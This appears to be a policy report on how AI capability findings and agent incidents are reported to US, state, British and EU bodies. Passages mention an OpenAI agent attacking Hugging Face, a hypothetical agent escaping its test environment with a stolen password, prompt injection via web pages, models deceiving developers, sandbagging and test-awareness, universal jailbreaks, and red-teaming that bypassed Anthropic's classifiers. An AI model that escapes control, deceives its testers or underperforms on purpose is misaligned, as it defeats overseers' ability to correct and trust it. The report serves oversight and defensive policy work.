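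The force met again on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and that members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. The same article reports that after an OpenAI agent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information on cyber threats was due to expire in December. If Congress let it lapse, lawyers would have a new reason to advise companies against reporting while the White House was asking for more reports.

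On 3 December officials met companies that had signed September's White House accord on AI controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor for model safety by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. An auditor may well come across dangerous capabilities, but the White House announced no date for sending such findings to an agency.

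### The October 2026 practices on AI agents

On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the central definition. An "SI control incident" (SI is the administration's term for AI) occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. In an SI control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, while in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, and one event can be both.

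Most of the practices concern prevention and clean-up, such as giving agents only the access they need, keeping logs that agents cannot alter, and restarting only after the company has checked its controls. When reporting an incident, a company first tells the people whose systems the agent compromised and meets its legal duties, which may include reports to CISA and the police. It can then volunteer information about the agent's behaviour to CAISSI and to NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, which a report of the break-in alone would leave out.

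Suppose a company tells an agent to fix bugs in a practice program overnight. The agent instead finds a way onto the internet and logs in to a medical supplier's server with a stolen password. The company should tell the supplier at once and report the break-in to CISA if a law requires it. It would also voluntarily tell CAISI and NSA how the agent left its test environment. If a firewall had stopped the agent at the last moment, the company could voluntarily share the near miss but would probably have nothing to report by law.

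If an outsider had planted an instruction on a web page that the agent read, the practices would treat the agent as instructed, so its behaviour would not count as a control incident, although the supplier would still have suffered a break-in. If the company had asked the agent to attack a practice server and it had succeeded far faster than any human expert, that would be a capability finding and not an incident. The finding would probably go to NSA under the June order, and the October practices would not apply to it.

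The practices do not require anyone to report to CISA, but other laws and contracts do. The broadest is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires companies in sectors such as energy and health to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once a detailed CISA rule takes effect. The agency postponed its final rule from 2025 to 2026. An AI developer has to check whether that rule is in force and whether its business falls within one of the covered sectors. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

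NIST presented the practices as a step toward the 2025 plan's recommendation on incident response, ExecutiveGov reported. NIST is also considering a new edition of its main guide to incident response and plans to study what AI-specific reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The new edition would have one part on cyberattacks involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other harmful behaviour. For now, companies have a definition of what to report about a runaway agent, but not about a model that is dangerous while doing exactly what its user asks.

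### California and New York

As written, state law is stricter than federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

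The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, such as a mass-casualty attack, and death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by a model that escapes control. Without harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, which is not known to have physically harmed anyone, would probably have been reportable only as this kind of deception, and lawyers could argue about whether it qualified.

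Another part of the law comes closer to requiring developers to report findings. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. These developers must also publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. The summaries can be general, and the law gives the state no right to the test data behind them.

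The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with earthquakes, fires and floods, and is poorly placed to judge a claim about virology. The law does let it pass incident reports to the federal government. It may also accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's, if the federal standard is at least as strict. The October practices would be a weak candidate for such a standard because they make reports on AI agents optional.

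In November 2026 a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended widening the reporting duty and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes other proposals, including a state power to order emergency shutdowns of dangerous systems and a change that might have state officials, not the companies, choose which auditor tests a model. The auditor change would affect what gets reported. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests models, told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. None of these proposals was law when the panel published them.

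New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The department has long required companies to report cyber breaches, which may be why the state chose it, but it has no more experience with weapons than California's emergency office does.

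A company that trains a large model in San Francisco and sells it in New York will send incident reports to California's disaster agency and New York's financial regulator, on different timetables. Staff in state offices generally lack the clearances to receive Restricted Data, so sending them a detailed account of a model's answer about nuclear weapons could breach federal law, even if the state demanded it.

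### Britain

Britain has no law that requires a developer to report a capability finding. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, relies on agreements with companies for access to some models before release. It can also exchange results with its American counterpart. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before their general release.

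The links with security bodies became more formal in February 2025, when the government gave the institute its present name. Ministers announced that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body, on the risks of advanced models. It would also share a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre for cyber expertise. That centre belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so Britain's main source of cyber advice is also inside an organisation that breaks into foreign systems. In Britain, however, developers usually bring their models to the civilian institute, which the intelligence agency supports, while the American order of June 2026 gives the decision to the intelligence agency.

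The route for nuclear findings is less clear. The government's 2025 announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud as the institute's concerns, but not nuclear weapons. Britain's warhead experts work at AWE, the state-owned company that builds the warheads, and the institute does not appear to have published an arrangement with AWE like the one between Anthropic and NNSA. A developer would presumably tell the institute, which could bring in AWE through the Ministry of Defence. This would be much easier to do quickly if the officials had already agreed who may see what.

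Cyber incidents have a separate, compulsory reporting system. Under regulations from 2018, operators of essential services such as power and transport must report serious incidents to their sector's regulator within 72 hours, and the regulator passes the information to the National Cyber Security Centre. An AI developer does not count as an operator of essential services merely because its model could attack one.

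### The European Union

The European Union has the most extensive compulsory duties, which apply to developers of what its AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, therefore learns of powerful models, sometimes before anyone has tested them.

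Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and keep records of the results, which the AI Office can demand. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay. The AI Office can also test a model itself and ultimately have it withdrawn from the European market. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

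A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the law. Most leading American developers signed, though Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each new model, including its evaluation results, by the time they put it on the market. They must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

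An American company that finds its new model can help a novice make a pathogen may have to tell the European Union, though it does not have to tell any U.S. federal agency. The report is due only by the release date, so European officials could learn of the danger on the day customers get the model. A company that keeps the model for internal use, or never sells it in Europe, may not have to send the report.

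Nuclear findings are an exception here as well. Signatories may remove material from their reports if a national security law requires it. The Atomic Energy Act is such a law for American companies, so the AI Office might receive a report without its most important nuclear passage. The AI Office also has no weapons designers to consult. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and the AI Act leaves national security to the member states.

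### Findings, receivers and duties in December 2026

| Type of finding or event | Receiver | Compulsory or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| US: hacking ability of an unreleased model | NSA decides whether the model is covered; Treasury and CISA help run the framework | Voluntary |
| US: biological or chemical ability | CAISSI | Voluntary |
| US: nuclear ability | NNSA or the Energy Department's Office of Classification | Voluntary, but the Atomic Energy Act limits who else may receive the details |
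| US: software flaw that a model finds | The software's maker; the Treasury-led clearinghouse | Voluntary |
| US: agent acting outside its instructions, or a near miss | CAISSI and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Voluntary |
| US: break-in to a computer system | CISA, and sometimes the police | Compulsory where another law or a contract requires it |
| California: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Compulsory, within 15 days |
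| California: catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Compulsory summary, normally every three months |
| New York: safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Compulsory from 1 January 2027, within 72 hours |
| Britain: dangerous ability of any kind | AI Security Institute | Voluntary |
| Britain: serious cyber incident at an essential service | Sector regulator, which informs the National Cyber Security Centre | Compulsory, within 72 hours |
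| EU: model that passes the systemic-risk threshold | European Commission, through the AI Office | Compulsory, within two weeks |
| EU: evaluation results for such a model | AI Office | Compulsory on request; signatories of the code send them by the release date |
| EU: serious incident involving such a model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Compulsory, without undue delay |

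## The case for sending findings straight to specialist agencies

One argument for reporting findings directly to specialist agencies is that they would have to respond to the threat. If a model can break into the control systems of water utilities, CISA will have to warn the utilities. If it can help someone grow a dangerous virus, the health department will have to find out whether existing tests and vaccines work against it. Reporting to another office first adds a step, and the official who passes the report on will usually know less about the threat than the specialist who finally receives it.

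The extra step also takes time. If an intermediary took a week to read a report, find the right office and arrange a secure transfer, the agency that has to act would lose almost a quarter of the 30 days that the June 2026 order allows.

Specialists are also better at judging whether a finding is real. A biologist who has worked with a virus may see that a set of instructions would fail at the second step, even if it reads like a textbook to a software engineer. Some of the knowledge needed to judge a finding is secret. If a model finds a flaw in a common make of office router, a general tester would record it as one of hundreds, but an NSA analyst might know that a foreign intelligence service has been trying to get into those routers for months.

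Hersman (2026) makes a similar point about weapons in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. She used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. She argues that companies need the government's intelligence on how hostile groups behave, much of it highly classified, because without it they are designing safeguards against theoretical risks.

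Even O'Brien and colleagues, who want a clearing house to receive reports, would leave the response to specialists because each sector's risks require knowledge of that sector. They note that many agencies must already defend the country against particular threats, whatever the source. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should receive reports first, and the answer may differ between cyber, biological and nuclear findings.

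### What CISA and NSA can do with a cyber warning

Advance notice is unusually useful in cyber because defenders can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. CISA can search the government's own code for the flaws a new model would find. It can also issue binding directives, which tell federal civilian agencies what to fix and by when. In June 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, described a coming directive that would ask agencies to rank flaws by risk. The approach had been to apply every patch as quickly as possible, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). Ranking flaws makes sense if models will soon find them faster than anyone can install patches.

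CISA cannot give such orders to hospitals, banks or power companies. It can only advise them and help them get defensive tools, although their security teams have often relied on that advice to decide what to deal with first.

The NSA's staff know from their own work what a skilled attacker can do, so they can judge whether a model's hacking is impressive or routine. The agency could also use a finding to break into foreign systems, which gives it a reason to keep some findings secret.

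### Who had Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Mythos Preview tested how well this works. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could look for flaws in their own systems first. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that NSA was among the users, although it is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the main civilian cyber agency, did not have the model. Anthropic had only briefed the agency on what it could do.

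CISA got full access around the second week of June, about seven weeks after that report, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House's cyber office had still not told CISA how to use the model. By then the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to get access, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

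| Body | Position in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA | Using the model by 19 April |
| CAISI | Reportedly testing it in April |
| CISA | Had a briefing by April, and full access around the second week of June |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access in April |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Had access in April; NSA's British counterparts used the model through it |
| ENISA | Due to get access from the start of June |

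Supporters of direct reporting can point to CISA's use of Mythos once it had access. *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, says that by early July a CISA team that tests the security of government systems was using the model to scan federal code. Two people familiar with the work said it had found a large number of flaws. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had scanned, and CISA did not comment, so it is hard to say how much the scans improved security. Still, the report suggests that CISA could have made good use of the seven weeks.

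The same events show a weakness in letting developers choose which agency to tell. Anthropic gave two agencies the same news but gave only one of them the model to check it with. The other, CISA, advises hospitals and utilities. The reason is unclear, and Axios could not tell whether the turmoil at CISA had played a part. Four Comcast employees argue in a paper for Aspen Digital that developers shouldn't decide alone who gets early access to such models, because no single company knows all the software that critical infrastructure depends on. Comcast runs communications networks and would like such access itself, but the argument is still sound.

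A briefing still has some value. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued in April and marked as free for anyone to share, warned that the model could find unknown flaws, develop ways to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks. But the bulletin drew on Anthropic's own statements and press reports, so a hospital's security chief could have learned much of it from a newspaper. The hospital needs a list of which of its systems are at risk, and an agency can write one only if it has the model or the results of someone else's tests.

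The June order was meant to make access more orderly. The White House finalised the voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose intelligence agency got Mythos through a British institute that depends on developers' goodwill.

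### CISA's losses and its hiring drive

An agency that receives a finding needs staff who can understand it. CISA lost about 1,000 employees in the first months of Trump's second term, nearly a third of its staff, a share that passed a third by the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House's fiscal 2026 budget proposed cutting the agency from 3,732 positions to 2,649. The fiscal 2027 proposal would cut about another $700 million and 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'*. The administration says this would return CISA to its core work of defending federal networks and helping critical infrastructure. Five congressional Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to find out what the cuts have done.

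The people who left CISA included members of its red teams, who attack systems to test their defences (Bhakta 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). They would have been well suited to judge whether a model's attack would work on a real network. A division that dealt with businesses, foreign governments and state and local officials effectively closed, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, and some organisations that used to ask CISA for help now go to consultants or industry groups. The division would have helped pass on a warning like the one about Mythos.

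The administration has since changed course. In June the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said CISA probably needed about 600 more people. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by 9 September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances before they could start. The White House later said that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected more than 400 others in the coming months. If they all arrive, CISA will have replaced roughly 600 of the 1,000 or more people it lost. It is odd that the administration is also asking Congress to cut 900 jobs, though some of those may be vacant. The wait for clearances matters more than usual because the June order makes the testing of models' hacking abilities classified, so recruits can't read the results until they are cleared.

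### What the health agencies could do

The health agencies have several ways to use a finding, but most are slow. Suppose a developer learns that its model can coach a novice through growing viruses from a particular family. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could check whether hospital tests detect those viruses and ask laboratories to watch for them. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the part of HHS that funds vaccines and treatments against such threats, could look for gaps in the country's existing vaccines and treatments and start funding work to fill them.

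HHS could also warn the companies that make DNA to order. If a model can redesign a dangerous sequence so that their screening software misses it, the companies could update the software. But HHS's screening guidance is voluntary, so a determined customer could look for a company that ignores it.

Detecting an outbreak early is the other defence. Graham (2026) reports in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* that officials in the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate said in September 2026 that new technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents.

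A 30-day head start is long enough to fix a lot of software but allows very little biological preparation. Even with enormous funding, the first Covid-19 vaccine took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation in the United States. Biological findings therefore need to arrive much earlier than cyber findings to be equally useful, and they need to be specific. Hersman cites a benchmark on which 2025 models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. An official who funds vaccines would learn from such a score that there may be a threat, but not which vaccine to buy.

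### Who would take a call about biology

Developers have two obvious agencies to call about a cyber finding, but it isn't clear whom they should call about a biological virus. Under President Biden, the White House had a team of up to 30 biosecurity experts that coordinated agencies with overlapping responsibilities. Under Trump, it has at times had nobody working only on biological threats, according to a Washington Post report that The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed* summarises. The few people covering the subject included an Air Force doctor, two CIA employees with little expertise in it, and a junior fellow who had no security clearance and so could not have read a classified finding.

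The Post also reported that the administration had closed a health-security unit at NSA and broken up teams at DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that worked on these threats. DHS's office for countering weapons of mass destruction is a plausible place to send a chemical or biological finding. Accounts of the Post's report include no staff or budget figures for that office and do not make clear whether the DHS team was part of it.

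HHS is still large but has also been shrinking. In March 2025 it announced plans to cut its full-time staff from 82,000 to 62,000. That August it said it would end 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. This was a particular loss for defense against AI-related threats, because mRNA is among the quickest ways to make a vaccine against a new virus.

The National Institutes of Health, the part of HHS that funds most medical research, has lost about a fifth of its workforce since January 2025, according to *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom, 2026). Its infectious-disease institute, NIAID, spends about a third of its $6.6 billion budget on dangerous pathogens and on protection against new diseases and chemical and radiation threats. NIAID staff told *Nature* that these subjects would probably become a lower priority.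 The White House's pandemic office, created in 2023, has been idle since June 2025.

The administration told the Post that its commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", and it has done some work on them. At the Pentagon, a former health official who led the accelerated Covid vaccine programme is helping to use AI to develop protection against future pandemics and biological attacks, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which cites the same Post report. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) argued in September that Trump should restore the White House's own capacity before the next crisis.

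Hersman says that government and industry have no "pre-established mechanisms" for sharing information on biological risks, whereas cyber has them, at least for unclassified information. Companies do share findings informally. According to the Post, OpenAI had recently given a series of briefings on biological risks to the White House and about half a dozen agencies, and CAISI tests models for biological risk. But companies lack an agreed office to report to, with staff who hold clearances and a secure way to send the details. OpenAI's briefings support her claim, since it would not have needed to brief so many agencies if it had known which one to tell.

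She adds that a company might break export-control law by passing on controlled weapons information, and that staying silent is therefore safer. This seems more of a problem when a company shares information with other companies, foreign employees or allied governments than when it reports to an American agency inside the United States, which would not usually count as an export. A cautious lawyer might still want the agency to confirm that in writing, so it helps to know which agency to ask.

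### Why nuclear findings are the easiest case

Direct reporting works best for nuclear weapons because it faces few of the obstacles found in other fields. NNSA and its laboratories hold nearly all the knowledge needed to judge an AI's answer about weapon design. The Atomic Energy Act limits who else may see the details, so passing a report through a general office could break the law unless its staff had the right clearances. NNSA also does not need to warn thousands of hospitals and utilities, because they could not act on a warning.

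Specialist agencies can also respond without a public announcement that would show would-be weapon-makers which model to use. A person with a good design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard. If a model gave useful help with some part of a weapon, NNSA could ask intelligence agencies to watch for people buying the relevant equipment and check that export controls cover it.

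NNSA's experts spent a year questioning Claude, which shows that a specialist agency and a developer can do this work together, though the work may since have stopped. But NNSA can also be affected by problems elsewhere in government. When the federal government shut down in October 2025, NNSA sent home about 1,400 of its federal employees and kept fewer than 400 at work. A developer that called during the furlough might have had to wait for an answer.

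Little of this applies to the other fields. Cyber knowledge is spread across companies, universities and criminals, and a warning is most useful when it reaches many defenders. Biological knowledge is mostly public, and no single agency has a role like NNSA's. Anyone who cites NNSA's work with Anthropic as a model for biology would have to explain which health agency would fill that role.

### Whether specialists can draw out what a model can do

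Critics of direct reporting doubt that weapons or disease experts know how to test a language model. A virologist might ask twenty questions, get only refusals or vague answers, and conclude the model is harmless. An engineer who removed the safeguards, gave the model software tools and trained it further on laboratory protocols might get a very different result from the same model. If the agency relied on the virologist's test and told the company it saw nothing to worry about, reporting the finding would have done harm.

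A developer that reports a finding has already got the model to show the dangerous capability. The agency then has to decide whether the model's answer is correct and what to do about it, which its experts are good at. This works when the developer tested well, but an agency that can't run its own tests won't notice if the developer tested badly or is playing down the result.

Specialist agencies can also draw on CAISI's testing expertise. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, so it had far more practice than any health agency. An HHS virologist and CAISI's engineers would probably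 learn more together than separately. But this argument concedes part of the case for sending findings straight to specialist agencies, because it requires CAISI to be involved from the start.

The objection is weakest for NSA, which employs professional hackers and is building its own model tests under the June order. It is strongest for HHS, whose staff have had much less reason to learn how to get the best performance from a language model.

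### The cost of many relationships

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a single office would spare developers from building a separate relationship with each agency. Each relationship requires a contact who answers, a confidentiality agreement, a secure way to send files and, for classified work, staff with clearances. Commerce expected its 2024 reporting rule to affect at most 15 companies. If all 15 dealt separately with five agencies (say CISA, NSA, NNSA, HHS and DHS), there would be 75 relationships to maintain. With a single office between them, there would be 20, one for each company and agency.

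Reporting directly to a specialist agency can also make leaks and theft less likely. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies worry about government offices leaking what they share, and each additional office that holds a report is another place from which someone could steal it. A nuclear finding that goes only to NNSA exists in fewer places than one that passes through an intermediary first. The number of copies grows when a company is unsure whom to tell and tells everyone.

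Large developers can maintain relationships with several agencies. OpenAI has briefed half a dozen, and Anthropic has dealt with NNSA, NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department. This is harder for companies like the one with fourteen employees, and for independent researchers, who often have no government contacts. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2024 that such people could report voluntarily but had little guidance on how to start. An agency could fix some of this at little expense by publishing a phone number, a form and a promise to reply within a few days.

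### Findings without an owner

A new model usually improves at many things at once, so its developer may have several findings in the same week. Suppose a model is somewhat better than its predecessor at hacking, laboratory planning and working for days without supervision. CISA, HHS and an agency yet to be determined would each receive one modest result. Someone who read all three might worry that a person could use the model to break into a laboratory's ordering system and plan an experiment with the materials ordered, but each agency would see only its own result.

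Agencies can handle some of this by agreeing that one leads and the others help, as they do with other threats that cross agency boundaries. That works for a finding that is mainly about disease and partly about computers. It works less well for the results that O'Brien and colleagues single out, such as a model that deceives its testers or acts on its own. Both fit poorly into any agency's responsibilities because the danger comes from how the model behaves, whatever it is working on.

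The October 2026 practices on AI agents fill part of this gap, but they cover only what an agent has already done or nearly done. A developer still has no specialist agency to report to if its tests suggest that its next model could evade supervision but it has not yet seen the model try.

Staffing problems at CISA and HHS only partly weaken the case for sending findings straight to them, because a clearing house or a general institute would have to hand its findings to the same depleted offices. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise. Thin staffing still affects who should hear first. If an agency's only biosecurity official has left, a report sent straight there may sit unread, and the developer may not find out.

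## The case for a general AI institute as the single point of contact

A developer that fears a depleted agency won't read its report could instead take every finding to a general AI institute, such as CAISI in the United States or the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain.

A model's abilities tend to improve together because they all come from the same weights. An institute can set up each new model once, so that each agency doesn't have to, and run all the tests, including some that no specialist agency would think to run. AISI, for example, tests the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The best available model's success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

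### How a weak test misses an ability

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Part of this work is deciding how much computing the model may use on a task, which testers measure in tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, and everything a model reads or writes uses tokens. Most tests cap the number of tokens to limit costs and keep results comparable.

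One AISI test, "The Last Ones", has a model attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's standard cyber tests allow 2.5 million. A tester who applied that cap here would have seen every model fail and might have reported that none could carry out such an attack. But in May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a recent version of Claude Mythos Preview, given a much larger budget, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

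The cap can also mislead testers when a model succeeds only occasionally. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A tester who made ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes at the lower budget (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60) and about a 3% chance at the higher one.

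AISI also measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. For the strongest models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so an official who relied on the score from the lower cap would overestimate the time left to prepare by about a year.

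A model also needs software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. With the better scaffold, the model used about 13% as many tokens to reach the same 25% success rate.

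The computing for a good test need not cost much. At the 50-million-token cap, AISI paid about $10 per run on average, so a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000. Longer tasks cost more. AISI estimates that a model needs billions of tokens to do a week of human work. But it is harder to find people who can build the scaffold and tell from the record of a run whether the model lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

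### How far the skill carries into biology

Some of these techniques work in many fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the same three to every benchmark it covered: budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, summaries that replaced the older parts of a long record, and up to 999 submissions per attempt. In AISI's own tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. A budget of up to 5 million tokens improved results on a set of mathematical and academic questions by about 22%.

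On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, no model improved when given more than its usual computing budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model can run a program to see whether it crashes, but it can't grow a virus to see whether its instructions work. Larger computing budgets, one of the most valuable techniques from cyber testing, may therefore add little in biology, where specialist agencies most need help testing models.

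Other parts of the skill do carry over. Testers in every field have to get past a model's refusals, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. Testers also have to consider whether a model is deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no reasoning about sandbagging, although a few models identified the situation as a test and behaved differently. A virologist who reads only a model's answers would be unlikely to notice either behavior.

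### What the British institute has measured

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Its published results show that one institute can produce useful findings in several fields.

| Test | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | 50% success in late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024 | Small, self-contained tasks |
| "The Last Ones", a simulated company network | Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 | No active defenders, and the attacker starts with access |
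| "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish any | Same as above |
| Solving problems with laboratory experiments | Best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts | Other AI models graded the answers |
| Non-experts writing instructions for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a workable result, compared with people using only the internet | Tests written instructions, not laboratory work |

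The last result is the closest to what a health official needs, because it includes a comparison group. But odds are easy to misread as probabilities. For example, if 10% of the internet group had written workable instructions, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34% of the other group did. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure would be about 67%. The estimate of 4.7 is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9.

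AISI also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence, because people who are making progress may have more questions to ask.

The biology results suggest that agencies other than health agencies can run such tests. But AISI needed people with doctorates in biology to set the expert scores, and laboratory work to check that some of the instructions were feasible. A general institute has to hire or borrow specialists in every field it tests.

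AISI says it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often can't fine-tune them. Only developers can allow this for closed models, so the quality of an institute's findings depends on how much developers trust it.

### Why a company might confide in an institute

A company that gives a regulator an unprotected model and a list of its failures may be supplying evidence against itself. Neither AISI nor CAISI has direct regulatory powers, so a company has less to fear from sharing the same material with them.

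Anthropic's work with both institutes shows how much a company may share on those terms. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company let government teams test its defences against jailbreaks before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones. It also gave them internal documents on how the safeguards worked and let them see the scores its classifiers gave their prompts. At critical stages, the two sides were in touch daily.

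The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers did not recognise them. One attack worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically.

This is good evidence of trust, since Anthropic was admitting serious flaws in its own product. It is weaker evidence about capability findings, because nearly everything Anthropic described was a vulnerability it could fix. Access to unprotected models also let the testers measure capabilities, but Anthropic did not publish those results. Nor did it say which institute found what. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, noted that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none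 found by the American one.

Other developers have made similar arrangements. By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing for dangerous capabilities and on safeguards. AISI says developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous and reproducible.

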